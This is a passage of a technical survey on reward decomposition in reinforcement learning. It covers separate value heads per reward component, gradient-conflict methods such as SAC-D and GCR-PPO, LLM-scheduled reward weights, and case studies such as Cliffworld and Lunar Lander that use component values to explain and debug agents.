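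Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared a single network with separate networks for points and novelty in an empty room of 15 × 15 cells containing one coin. Picking up the coin earned 1 point and ended the episode. A policy trained only for points should go straight to the coin, while one trained mostly for novelty should avoid it and visit the rest of the room. The single network became worse at learning the direct route as the weight on novelty grew, while the separate networks were much less affected. They note that the problem depends on the episode ending at the coin, because otherwise both policies could begin by picking it up.

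The benefit also appeared in ten difficult Atari games, where Agent57's average score, measured against human play and capped at the human level, dropped by more than 20% without the separate networks. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes the design mainly as a way to keep the updates for score and novelty from interfering with each other, which matters most when the two rewards favour different behaviour. That may be why Burda and colleagues found no such benefit. They trained one policy with a fixed balance between the rewards and rescaled the novelty reward to keep its size steady, whereas Agent57 has to learn 32 policies that may need to act in opposite ways.

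The coin room also shows that a score value depends on the policy the agent follows. When the agent is two steps from the coin, a move toward it has a score value close to 1 under a policy that will pick it up and close to 0 under a policy that will turn away. Both values are correct, but a reader has to know which of the 32 policies the agent is following to interpret either one.

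## Experiments with one policy trained from several component values

When actions are continuous, a separate policy network chooses them, and the component heads belong to a critic used to train that network. Each head estimates its component's future reward under the current policy, and training changes the policy to raise the total.

Because all the heads evaluate the same policy, their values sum to the value of the total reward, and own-greedy attractors don't arise. The components' gradients, which are lists of numbers giving the direction in which to adjust a network's parameters, can still conflict.

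### How opposed gradients cancel

Suppose the lander's policy has only two parameters. The landing value rises fastest when the parameters move in the direction (2, 1), and the fuel value rises fastest in the direction (−2, 1). The dot product of these two gradients is −4 + 1 = −3, which is negative, so a small step along either gradient lowers the other component's value. Adding the gradients gives (0, 2), so the first parameter doesn't change, even though it affects both values most.

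Projection removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. To protect landing, the agent changes the fuel gradient to

$$g_{\text{fuel}} - \frac{g_{\text{fuel}}\cdot g_{\text{land}}}{\lVert g_{\text{land}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{land}} = (-2,\,1) + \tfrac{3}{5}\,(2,\,1) = (-0.8,\;1.6)$$

which has a dot product of zero with the landing gradient. For a small step, each component improves in proportion to the dot product of the step with that component's original gradient:

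| Update | Step | Landing gain | Fuel gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Project the fuel gradient, then add | (1.2, 2.6) | 5 | 0.2 |

Landing now gains as much as if the fuel penalty did not exist, and fuel gains almost nothing.

Projection also changes the goal of training, so the agent no longer maximises the total reward that its designer specified. At the best policy for that total, the component gradients cancel. If the landing gradient is (2, 1), the fuel gradient is (−2, −1). Projection then deletes the whole fuel gradient, and the policy keeps moving toward safer landings, even though each further step lowers the fuel reward by more than it raises the landing reward.

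Gradients can also conflict inside the critic, where every head's prediction error updates the layers the heads share. This conflict makes the values harder to learn but doesn't change which values are correct.

### SAC-D and its two repairs

MacGlashan and colleagues modified soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions that also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its choices. Their version, SAC-D, has a head for each reward component and one more for the randomness bonus. They compared it with SAC on eight simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot called Ant. The simulators already calculated the reward as a sum, so the researchers only had to expose its parts. They kept the published settings for SAC and trained each method ten times per task.

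The naive version, which only gave SAC's critic more outputs, scored well below SAC. To avoid overestimates, SAC trains two critic networks and uses the lower of their two estimates. The naive version took the lower estimate separately for each component, which caused part of the drop in score. Suppose one network predicts 90 for landing and −19 for fuel, a total of 71, and the other predicts 84 and −11, a total of 73. The lower values for each component add up to 84 − 19 = 65, which is below both totals. This is the own-greedy error in reverse, since a sum of minima is at most the minimum of the sums. SAC-D instead finds the network with the lower total and uses all of that network's component values.

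The other repair was conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which SAC-D applies to the critic but not the policy. It weights the heads' gradients to maximize the smallest improvement any component gets from each step. In practice, it gave the smallest weights to the heads with the largest errors. With both repairs, SAC-D slightly outscored SAC overall, although its scores varied more. It clearly beat SAC on the obstacle version of the walker task, and again when MacGlashan and colleagues reran the comparison to rule out timing differences between their computers. On that task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran only 26.

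The second repair, CAGrad, was necessary in Ant, where SAC-D with only the shared choice of network did worse than every other method. MacGlashan and colleagues traced the failure to early episode endings, which are rare even for an untrained Ant, so the critic has few examples to learn from. When an episode does end early, all future reward stops at once and every head's prediction is far off. A single head predicting the total would have a smaller error, because positive and negative errors partly cancel in the total. For example, if the forward-progress head predicts 300 and the motor-cost head predicts −200 just before the end, their squared errors are 90,000 and 40,000, while a single head predicting the total of 100 would have a squared error of 10,000.

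To test this explanation, they trained both methods on a version of Ant that never ends early. Both methods improved, the critic's error fell sharply, and the gap between the two methods shrank. The explanation still does not account for why the naive version, which has the same heads and the same rare endings, did better on the original task.

### Giving some components priority

Many robotics researchers use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose critic estimates the value of a state, not of each action. PPO then calculates an action's advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The heads of such a critic predict how much of each component will follow from the current state, but they don't compare actions. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that component values are more loosely tied to decisions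 in methods that learn from measured returns.

In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) gave PPO a value head for each reward component and calculated a separate policy gradient from each component's advantages. Their method, GCR-PPO, divides the components into task terms, such as reaching a target speed, and regularisers, such as a penalty for high torque. When a regulariser's gradient conflicts with a task gradient, the method projects only the regulariser's gradient. When two gradients from the same group conflict, it projects both.

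GCR-PPO scored higher than PPO on ten of 13 tasks from the IsaacLab robot simulator, with ten runs per method. The average gain was about 4.6%, but the median was 1%, and nearly nine tenths of the average gain came from two tasks. The score rose from 277 to 330 for a running humanoid and from 23 to 33 for a two-legged robot that walks while moving its arms. Tasks with more conflicting pairs of gradients tended to gain more, which supports the idea that conflict was limiting PPO's performance.

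Munn and colleagues also built harder tasks by adding up to four objectives to humanoid running, such as long strides or low energy use, and up to six to a throwing task. PPO often settled on satisfying one objective at the expense of the rest. GCR-PPO scored 79.7% higher on running and 2.6% higher on throwing. To find out which part of the method was responsible, they tested simpler versions against PPO:

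| Version | 13 IsaacLab tasks | Running and throwing with added objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads, gradients added | +2.1% | −12.0% |
| Projection, all components equal | +4.8% | −17.3% |
| Projection, task terms first | +4.6% | +41.2% |

Separate heads alone made little difference on the standard tasks and hurt performance on the harder ones. This is roughly what the mathematics would lead us to expect, because the component gradients sum to the ordinary gradient. The two methods differ only because the critic learns differently and PPO limits the size of each update separately for every component. On the harder tasks, the gain came from the priority order, which is extra information that the designer supplied and ordinary PPO did not use. The extra calculation lengthened training by at most 54%.

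### Weights chosen by a language model

A designer can also change the components' weights while the policy is learning. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, used the language model GPT-4o to do this for PPO agents with one value head per component. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a set of formulas that calculate weights from the average and variance of each component's returns. For example, one formula gives more weight to components with high returns, and another gives more weight to those improving fastest. Every 100 rounds of training, GPT-4o received the latest returns and picked a formula. It also wrote an extra reward component for each task.

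The full method beat PPO on all six simulated robot tasks, by 6.48% on average. Without the additional reward, the average gain was about 4.3%, so roughly a third of the improvement came from that reward rather than from the weights. The choice of formula mattered. Picking formulas at random did worse than PPO on three of the six tasks, and an earlier method with a single hand-written formula did worse on Ant (8,852 against PPO's 9,503) and on a robot hand that turns a cube. The six-task comparison included no agent with separate heads and constant weights, so we can't tell from it whether the heads helped by themselves.

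Scheduled weights also make the policy harder to explain later. The heads predict unweighted components under the current policy, but that policy was trained on a series of different weighted sums. Adding the final values with equal weights would give a total that the agent may never have been trained to increase.

### Several rewards for generated images

A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Researchers can treat each step as an action and the half-finished image as a state, and give a reward once the image is complete. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) turned a copy of the generator into a critic that predicts the final reward from a half-finished image. For training with several rewards, the critic has shared layers and one small head per reward.

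The experiments used three equally weighted rewards. CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt, HPSv2.1 predicts which images people will prefer, and GenEval checks whether the requested objects are present and correctly arranged. The comparison included GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no critic, and a critic with a single head for all three rewards.

| Generator | Training method | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
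|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Separate heads | 0.290 | 0.344 | 0.499 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One shared head | 0.280 | 0.314 | 0.424 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GRPO | 0.281 | 0.347 | 0.469 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Separate heads | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GRPO | 0.280 | 0.339 | 0.771 |

The first two rows are a close test of separate values because they use the same generator and rewards, and separate heads did better on all three measures. The critic with one shared head did worse than having no critic. Liang and colleagues suggest that separate heads reduce interference between rewards and cope better with their different scales. The comparison with GRPO is less clear because, on the larger generator, separate heads scored much higher on GenEval but lower on the other two rewards.

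Training on several rewards also had a benefit that doesn't depend on separate heads. With GenEval as the only reward, the generator learned to draw the right objects and leave out the background. Adding HPSv2.1 restored the background, although such shortcuts could return if training went on long enough.

### Methods without a critic, including for language models

GRPO came from research on language models, where developers often combine rewards for qualities such as correctness and brevity. It generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With more than one reward, a developer can rescale each reward within the group before adding them. Suppose four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0 for correctness and 10, 0, 10 and 0 for brevity. Subtracting each reward's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives 1, 1, −1 and −1 for correctness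 and 1, −1, 1 and −1 for brevity. The sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely.

These numbers show how finished answers compare with each other on each reward. They aren't component values, because they don't estimate how much correctness or brevity will follow from a half-written answer. They therefore provide no forecast to read while the model writes or to check against later results. A language model trained with PPO and one value head per reward would provide such forecasts. Both kinds of training can use the same list of rewards, so the list alone doesn't show whether there are component values to inspect.

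### Critics split by goal

Long tasks often break down into subgoals, and a critic can estimate a value for each. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, trained agents to reach distant places with the help of a planner that lists intermediate goals $g_1, \dots, g_n$. The policy receives only the final goal $g_n$, so it can work without the planner after training. The critic's value for the whole plan is

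$$V(s;\,g_1,\dots,g_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} V(s,\,g_i;\,g_n)$$

where each term is the expected discounted reward for reaching $g_i$ under the policy that is heading for $g_n$. Each term is therefore a general value function for a policy that the agent really follows. One network computes all the terms, taking the subgoal as an input, so a plan can have any length.

A rival method trains the policy to approach a distant goal with the same actions it would use to reach the halfway point. With this method, a simulated one-legged hopper leapt toward the goal and could not recover its balance. The method of Serris and colleagues avoided this because a robot that falls also misses the later subgoals. It had the best average score over five environments with 30 runs each. A simpler agent, which received a bonus for progress along the plan and learned one total value, did slightly better with the hopper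 and a two-legged walker but clearly worse with a four-legged robot in a maze. Much of the benefit therefore came simply from rewarding subgoals.

*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in simulated kitchens, where a robot arm has up to 1,200 steps to finish jobs such as loading a dishwasher. The robot first imitated demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning. Robots trained only on the current subgoal failed to plan for later ones. One put a kettle on a tray without leaving room for a mug, then knocked the kettle off the counter when it tried to add the mug. VADAR trains a single policy on a sum of subgoal values that includes later subgoals. It was the only method that learned to load the dishwasher reliably.

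Two further experiments separate the possible reasons for this result:

- One agent had a critic that learned all the subgoal values, but its policy used only the value of the final goal. It still did much better in the kitchens than an agent whose critic learned only that one value.
- Another agent added up the subgoal rewards first and learned a single value for the sum. It failed on the harder kitchen tasks.

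The first result suggests that predicting nearby events helps the shared layers learn features useful for predicting distant ones. If so, separate heads would help most where the final reward is rare and far away. The robots in IsaacLab receive reward at nearly every step, which may be why separate heads helped so little there.

Saxena and colleagues also tested two ordinary reward components in a small game where the agent pushes a block to a target without touching an obstacle. With a low weight on safety, separate heads and a single head did about equally well. When the safety weight was five times the standard value, the single-head agent almost never succeeded, while the two-head agent got only moderately worse. The separate heads may not explain all of this difference, because only the two-head agent had a cap on its task values.

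### Whether the heads are accurate

The direct way to check a head is to run the policy from many states, add up the component's discounted rewards from each, and compare the totals with the head's predictions. MacGlashan and colleagues did this in Lunar Lander, where it helped them find a fault in the agent's inputs, and in the walker task with obstacles. They report no such comparison for their other six tasks. The main experiments on GCR-PPO, scheduled weights, image generation and planned subgoals measure how well the agents perform, not how well the heads predict. Serris and colleagues warn that their critic may be unreliable for goals that are far away or that the agent has seldom explored.

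Good performance is weak evidence that the value heads are accurate. A policy update depends on how the total value differs between actions, so a head that is 50 points too high for every action in a state doesn't affect the update. PPO tolerates even more error because it subtracts the critic's prediction from the measured return. If that return runs to the end of the episode, an error in the prediction makes learning noisier but doesn't change the average direction of the update.

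Saxena and colleagues came closer to a direct check by testing their critic on a fixed policy. At each decision, the policy proposed several short action sequences and the critic picked the one with the highest value. With four proposals, the critic with subgoal values raised the success rate at arranging a tea tray from 23% to 55%, while a critic trained only on the final goal left it at 23%. In a task that involves hanging a tool on a frame, the success rates were 32% without a critic, 77% with subgoal values and 44% with the final goal alone.

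With 64 proposals instead of four, success at the tea task fell back to 22%. If the critic ranked actions correctly, adding proposals would not lower success. Saxena and colleagues explain that a larger set contains more unusual actions, whose values the critic is more likely to get wrong. The test also scored actions by the combined value, so it can't show whether any one head was accurate.

Some of VADAR's heads do not estimate a pure component. Their targets have a cap, and in the version based on SAC, every head includes the bonus for randomness, which SAC-D keeps in a separate head. By default, the sum that trains VADAR's policy also leaves out the current subgoal and counts only the later ones. While the robot reaches for a cup, the head for grasping the cup may predict success correctly, but its value has a weight of zero.

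## Case studies that use component values to find faults

A low score doesn't show which part of an agent is at fault, and a faulty head can go unnoticed if the agent still performs well. Several groups have looked for such faults by examining the component values behind individual decisions. Many of them compare actions using one of two formats that Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced.

### Comparing two actions

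A reward difference explanation subtracts the component values of one action from those of another. If the agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$ in state $s$, the gap for component $c$ is

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive gap counts in favour of $a_1$ and a negative gap counts against it. If the aggregator sums the values, the gaps add up to the difference between the two totals. Suppose a lander prefers firing a side engine to coasting, with these gaps:

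| Component | Gap |
|---|---|
| Crash | +8 |
| Distance | +3 |
| Angle | +1 |
| Fuel | −2 |
| Velocity | −4 |
| Total | +6 |

A chart of five gaps is easy to read, but a chart of twenty is not. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of two short lists. The list of advantages, $M^{+}$, is the smallest set of positive gaps that outweighs all the negative gaps together. The list of disadvantages, $M^{-}$, shows why every item in $M^{+}$ is needed. It is the smallest set of negative gaps that would outweigh $M^{+}$ if $M^{+}$ lost its smallest item:

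$$\sum_{c\in M^{+}}\Delta_c > d, \qquad d=\sum_{\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

$$\sum_{c\in M^{-}}|\Delta_c| > v, \qquad v=\sum_{c\in M^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in M^{+}}\Delta_c$$

In the example, the disadvantages total $d = 6$. The crash gap of 8 alone exceeds this, so $M^{+}$ contains only crash. Removing crash leaves $v = 0$. Either disadvantage alone would exceed that, and the larger is chosen to break the tie, so $M^{-}$ contains only velocity. The short explanation is that avoiding a crash outweighs the loss on velocity.

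The short explanation leaves out distance, angle and fuel. It also doesn't show whether the agent would have made the same choice without the crash component. Here it would not, because the other gaps add up to −2. If the distance gap were +7 instead of +3, they would add up to +2, and the agent would fire the engine even without the crash component. The short explanation would be the same, although the crash component would then be sufficient for the choice but no longer necessary.

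Small errors in the heads can also change the lists a great deal. If the velocity gap moves from −5.9 to −6.1, the short explanation grows from two components, crash and velocity, to four. The disadvantages now total 8.1, so crash alone no longer outweighs them. Distance joins the list of advantages, and fuel joins the list of disadvantages.

Neither format shows when the rewards will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the treasure at the end of the upper route has a value of 3.26 and the coins have a total value of 3.52. The gaps for flying down are therefore +3.52 for coins and −3.26 for treasure. Both routes yield 4 points, and the coins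 have a higher value only because they come sooner, but a reader who sees these gaps might conclude that the drone prefers coins to treasure. Towers and colleagues instead split the value by time step, which gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for the lower route and four zeros followed by 3.26 for the upper one.

### Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues built a tool that lets a developer step through a recorded episode, pick two actions and see both kinds of explanation. They first tried it on Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasure chests. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff, and gains 10 for a gold bar and 15 for the better chest. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a chest, but not when it reaches gold. The best route skirts a row of cliffs to reach the better chest.

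The grid is small enough to calculate component values exactly, so the researchers could check the heads' estimates directly. They trained drDQN (the neural-network version of drQ), drDSARSA (the Sarsa version) and HRA. At intervals during training, they calculated the true component values of each agent's current greedy policy and measured the average difference from the learned ones. Over five runs, drDQN and drDSARSA learned the best route and their errors fell almost to zero. HRA's errors stayed large, and it didn't learn the route.

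The drDQN result agrees with the convergence theorem for drQ, but each head was a linear network with one input per grid cell, which is effectively a table. The result therefore gives little evidence about heads that have to generalise across states.

HRA's failure is more informative. In the cell directly below the chest, the agent should step up and collect the treasure. Instead it moved right, hit the wall, and did so again until time ran out. The treasure head gave similar values to all four actions. The gold head, however, gave extra value to the three that would not end the episode, because an own-greedy gold head assumes that the agent will go and fetch gold next. If the agent could reach one gold bar on its sixth move, for example, the two actions would compare as follows with the discount factor of 0.99:

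| Action | Treasure head | Gold head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step up to the chest | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Walk into the wall | 14.85 | 9.51 | 24.36 |

This is the attractor problem again, and the agent never collects either reward.

The gold gap correctly explains the agent's choice, since the agent would have stepped up without it. But it is wrong as a forecast, because this agent will never collect the gold. A developer who read the gap as a forecast would look for a route from the wall to the gold. A developer who compared it with what the agent actually collected would find the fault in the gold head, which is possible only because gold has its own head.

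### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, drDQN and drDSARSA learned to land safely and consistently. Juozapaitis and colleagues inspected the agents' decisions and were surprised to find that the shaping rewards determined nearly all of them. Close to the landing pad, where they thought avoiding a crash should matter most, the short explanation for firing the main engine consisted mainly of the velocity and distance rewards. The rewards that define the task, such as those for landing and crashing, had hardly any effect.

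Juozapaitis and colleagues present this as a warning, since a designer ultimately cares about landing, not the bonus for being near the pad. However, a small crash gap doesn't mean the agent is indifferent to crashing, because a good policy can usually recover from one bad action. If coasting for one step raises the chance of a crash from 1% to 2%, a 100-point penalty produces a gap of only about 1 point. The velocity reward changes immediately with speed, so it can easily produce a larger gap. Slowing down also helps prevent a crash, so the agent might choose the same action without the shaping reward. Retraining without the shaping rewards, or with smaller ones, would test whether they distort the policy, but Juozapaitis and colleagues don't report such a test.

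HRA failed to land and kept getting worse, either flying out of the frame or toppling over and crashing. Before one crash, the gaps between the two actions' component values showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the agent ended its episodes early to escape further penalties, and blame training the heads separately.

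They also found very large positive values in some of HRA's penalty heads, including the one for velocity, which is impossible because a penalty never adds points. They traced the problem to Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the network's weights. Its adaptive step size can push some values slightly above zero early in training, and the errors grow when later updates use those values as targets. If the values were stored in a table, the largest positive value would shrink, since each update multiplies it by at most 0.99 and then subtracts any penalty. This fits their view that the fault lay in how the network learned, although they don't report repeating the run with a different optimiser.

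The impossible values cast some doubt on the explanation that HRA was escaping penalties. The gaps still explain which action HRA picked, but if they came partly from runaway errors, they don't measure the penalties it would have avoided.

Juozapaitis and colleagues rightly say it is unclear how anyone would have noticed the wrong signs without separate values. But an agent with a single value has no velocity head to go wrong, so component heads may introduce some of the faults they expose.

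### Measuring a component's influence

Comparing two actions works well when there are only four, but a lander with continuous controls can choose any amount of thrust. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure how strongly each component affects the action. Ideally, a component's influence would be the distance between the best policy's action and the action of the best policy for a reward without that component. This would require training a new agent for every component, so they use the slopes of the learned values instead:

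$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_{a} Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_{a} Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \rVert$$

Here $\bar a$ is the policy's chosen action, $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. Each gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the action and how quickly the value would rise. Since $Q_{\neg i} = Q - w_iQ_i$, where $w_i$ is the component's weight, the formula simplifies to

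$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,|w_i|\,\lVert \nabla_{a} Q_i(s,\bar a) \rVert$$

A component's influence depends on how much its value changes with the action, not on how large the value is. A component worth 500 points at every level of thrust may make up most of the total, but its slope is zero, so it can't affect the choice of thrust. A fuel value that falls from −2 to −6 as thrust increases does affect that choice. A component's fractional influence is its influence divided by the sum of all the components' influences.

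The shortcut can give a different answer from the ideal definition. Suppose an agent makes a single decision about thrust $a$, and two components have values of $-a^2$ and $-10(a-1)^2$. The sum is highest at a thrust of about 0.91. Removing the second component would move the best thrust to 0, while removing the first would move it only to 1. The second component therefore has ten times the influence of the first under the ideal definition. But the slopes of the two components are equal and opposite at 0.91, so the shortcut assigns half of the influence to each.

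The same thing happens whenever the policy has found the best action and that action is strictly inside its allowed range, because the slopes must then cancel out. With more components, none can have more than half the fractional influence at that point. A higher figure means that the policy has not reached the best action according to its critic, or that the action is at the limit of its range. The measure is therefore easier to interpret during training, when the components are still changing the policy.

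MacGlashan and colleagues used component values to analyze a two-legged robot's run over an obstacle course. The component for forward progress had the most influence for most of the run. The penalty for falling had more influence when the robot nearly fell into a pit, and again when it met an obstacle it failed to pass. They inferred that the robot had learned to stand still rather than risk a fall, and that more exploration might help if the obstacle was passable.

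In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty's influence, averaged over ten training runs, started high and later declined. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may rely too much on shaping. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same possible problem using a different learning method and measure. Several other components never had much influence, and the designer could consider removing them.

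### Three repairs

MacGlashan and colleagues then used SAC-D to find and repair three problems.

Comparing each head's predictions with the rewards the lander went on to collect revealed a missing input. Most heads' predictions matched well, but the landing head's prediction stayed flat at the end of a flight while the correct value was rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's inputs don't change during the wait. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a wait of 40 steps, for example, the correct value would rise from 67 to 100 while the head kept receiving the same input.

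MacGlashan and colleagues added an input showing how long the craft had been still. To test this solution, they trained two new models to predict the landing reward from 2,000 recorded flights, one with the extra input and one without. On the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05 with the extra input, and the correlation with the correct values rose from 0.52 to 0.996. This is strong evidence that they had found the cause of the bad predictions. It doesn't show that the lander flew better, since both models learned from flights by the same policy. A single value head would probably have had the same flat stretch, but the separate heads showed which reward to investigate.

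The crash head had a problem with its sign. Once the agent had learned to land, the predicted crash penalty drifted above and below zero, although it can never be positive. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the head's training target at zero:

$$y_{\text{crash}} = \min\bigl(0,\; r_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\bigr)$$

They also added a loss for any positive prediction. This kept the predictions negative and made the head easier to interpret, which matters if people rely on it. The agent's performance didn't change, so the fault had not harmed its landings. The fault was clearest when they cut the agent's store of past experience from 1,000,000 steps to 20,000, and they used this smaller store for the comparison they published.

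MacGlashan and colleagues' third repair did change behaviour. Early in training, a walker on the obstacle course is far more likely to fall than to move forward, so it soon learns to stand still. The penalty for falling had the most influence at this stage, while the predicted and actual rewards for forward progress were close to zero. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight at 0.01 and raised it almost to 1 over the first million training steps. In ten runs with each setting, the agents with the changing weight made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 steps.

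Of the three cases, the walker provides the best evidence that component values can guide a useful change, because the diagnosis led to a prediction about behaviour that the experiment confirmed. However, a developer who saw the robot standing still might have suspected the penalty without separate value estimates. The repair made learning faster, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that SAC-D eventually learns good policies for both the lander and the walker without these repairs.

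### Chosen cases and missing comparisons

In all these cases, the researchers chose the agents, the moments to inspect and the faults to report. Such cases can show that component values sometimes lead a developer to a real fault, but not how often the values suggest the wrong cause or how many faults they fail to reveal. No study has compared how long developers take to find the same faults with and without component values.

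Later papers often give an explanation without checking the values behind it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several that combine component gaps with other methods, and *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) uses both formats for agents that adjust video compression. In the Atari game Gopher, *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares moving left with moving left while pressing the fire button. It concludes that the gopher influenced the move because the gap is +0.396 for the gopher component and −0.047 for the ground component. That follows if the gaps describe the agent's calculation, but they may not predict what the agent will collect, as with the gold head in Cliffworld.

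Exact checks are still possible in small worlds. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* includes one for a taxi that must collect a passenger without running out of fuel. Traffic blocks one move in ten, and a blocked move still uses fuel. The taxi earns 10 points for a pickup and 20 for a drop-off, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Separate predictors estimate the chance of each event at each future step. Multiplying these chances by the rewards gives the expected reward from each event at each step.

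The predictions showed that with 10 units of fuel, the taxi would drive straight to the passenger and then the destination, despite a small risk of running out. With 9 units, it would refuel first. The paper suggests increasing the penalty for running out if a designer wants the taxi to refuel in both cases, but does not retrain the taxi to test this.

The predicted chances were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001 when compared with exact calculations. But the worst errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and 0.78 for actions it rejected. An explanation that compares two actions needs good predictions for both, so some comparisons may be unreliable despite the low average error.

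Much larger systems also use separate values. *DriveZero* (2026), a self-driving system from Xiaomi's electric-car division, has a critic with eight value channels that add up to the total. The channels help to train the critic and diagnose problems, while the policy learns from a single combined reward. Part of that reward is the product of six scores for qualities such as safety and comfort. Raising comfort from 0.5 to 1 can double the product when safety scores 1, but adds nothing when safety scores 0. There is no single correct way to divide such a product into six amounts that add up to it, so a reader needs to know how the designers divided it before interpreting a channel.

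### Language models that explain the values

Charts of component values assume that the user knows which actions to compare. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, put ChatGPT between the heads and the user instead. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm picks up cubes and leaves bowls on the table, with a preference for some colours over others. One head predicts the colour reward and another the shape reward. ChatGPT receives a description of the task and the values of a few options, then answers questions about the robot's choice. One prompt contained these values:

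| Option | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube, chosen | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Blue cube, alternative | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

When asked why the robot preferred its choice to the red cube, ChatGPT answered that a higher colour value outweighed a lower shape value, which matches the numbers. Lu and colleagues also use a simpler rule, which names the component with the highest value for the chosen action as the main reason. Here the rule would name colour, at 0.557, but the chosen option is worse than the closest alternative on colour by 0.020 and wins because it is better on shape by 0.090. A large value that hardly differs between the best options has little effect on the choice, and the influence measure avoids the mistake of treating it as the main reason.

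Lu and colleagues give example conversations but don't measure how often the answers agree with the component values. They argue that the explanations are somewhat reliable because the robots perform well, with their robot arm making the best choice about 91% of the time. However, a policy can succeed even when its component values are wrong.

Language models can also act on a diagnosis, and a false alarm can then make the agent worse. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tests a system in which a language model revises the reward in response to automatic checks on training. The checks don't use component values. One looks for reward hacking, where the agent earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Switching this check off raised the success rate on one task from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had been causing harmful revisions. But switching off a check for weak shaping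 rewards lowered success on another task from 93% to 64%. Each setting had only three runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Huang and colleagues used weight scheduling to automate the kind of adjustment that MacGlashan and colleagues made by hand. Their method worked better when the language model, GPT-4o, picked a formula for the weights than when it set them directly. With directly set weights, the robots did worse than ordinary PPO on three of six tasks.

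*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five language-model agents. One interprets the user's question and selects a tool, one writes code, one checks it, one suggests corrections and one explains the result. In the test problem, a controller must use two pumps to keep the lower two of four connected water tanks at their target levels. The controller's reward subtracts points for errors in each of those two levels and for sudden changes to the pumps.

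The controller has no component heads. When a user asks what the controller's actions are meant to achieve, the coding agent rewrites the reward function to return each part separately. The system then simulates the controller's future actions and plots the rewards. For one moment in the test, the written explanation was that the controller would first correct the level with the larger error, even though this meant abrupt pump changes, and would balance the two levels later.

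Kim and colleagues tested the system with 90 questions. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 matched 97.5% of them to the right kind of tool, while the smallest model they tried matched 85% without examples. These figures measure how well the system interpreted the questions. They judged the explanations by reading a selection of them, and did not run a user study or score how accurately the system had split the reward. They also report correcting an error in their code for measuring the importance of each input, after the system had produced fluent explanations from the faulty charts. The explaining agent could not detect that the charts were wrong, though the correction didn't change the paper's main conclusions.

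With an accurate simulator, developers can simulate the rewards for existing agents without relying on heads that may be inaccurate. However, the simulation shows what the policy will collect, not the estimates that led to its choice. In Cliffworld, a simulation of HRA would show the agent hitting the wall and collecting nothing, but not the gold head's estimate of future gold, which kept the agent there. A developer with access to both the simulated rewards and the estimates could compare them for each component, as MacGlashan and colleagues did when they found the fault in the landing head.

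## Experiments on whether people understand agents better with component values

In the case studies, researchers examined agents they had built or trained themselves. Experiments with participants test whether component values also help people who know little about an agent. Such experiments are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

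Whether component values help people understand an agent depends on how researchers measure understanding. A person can like an explanation and still fail to predict the agent's next action, or predict the action well and miss a fault in the agent. Most experiments with component values instead measure how well people can describe what the agent is trying to do.

### Describing an agent in a strategy game

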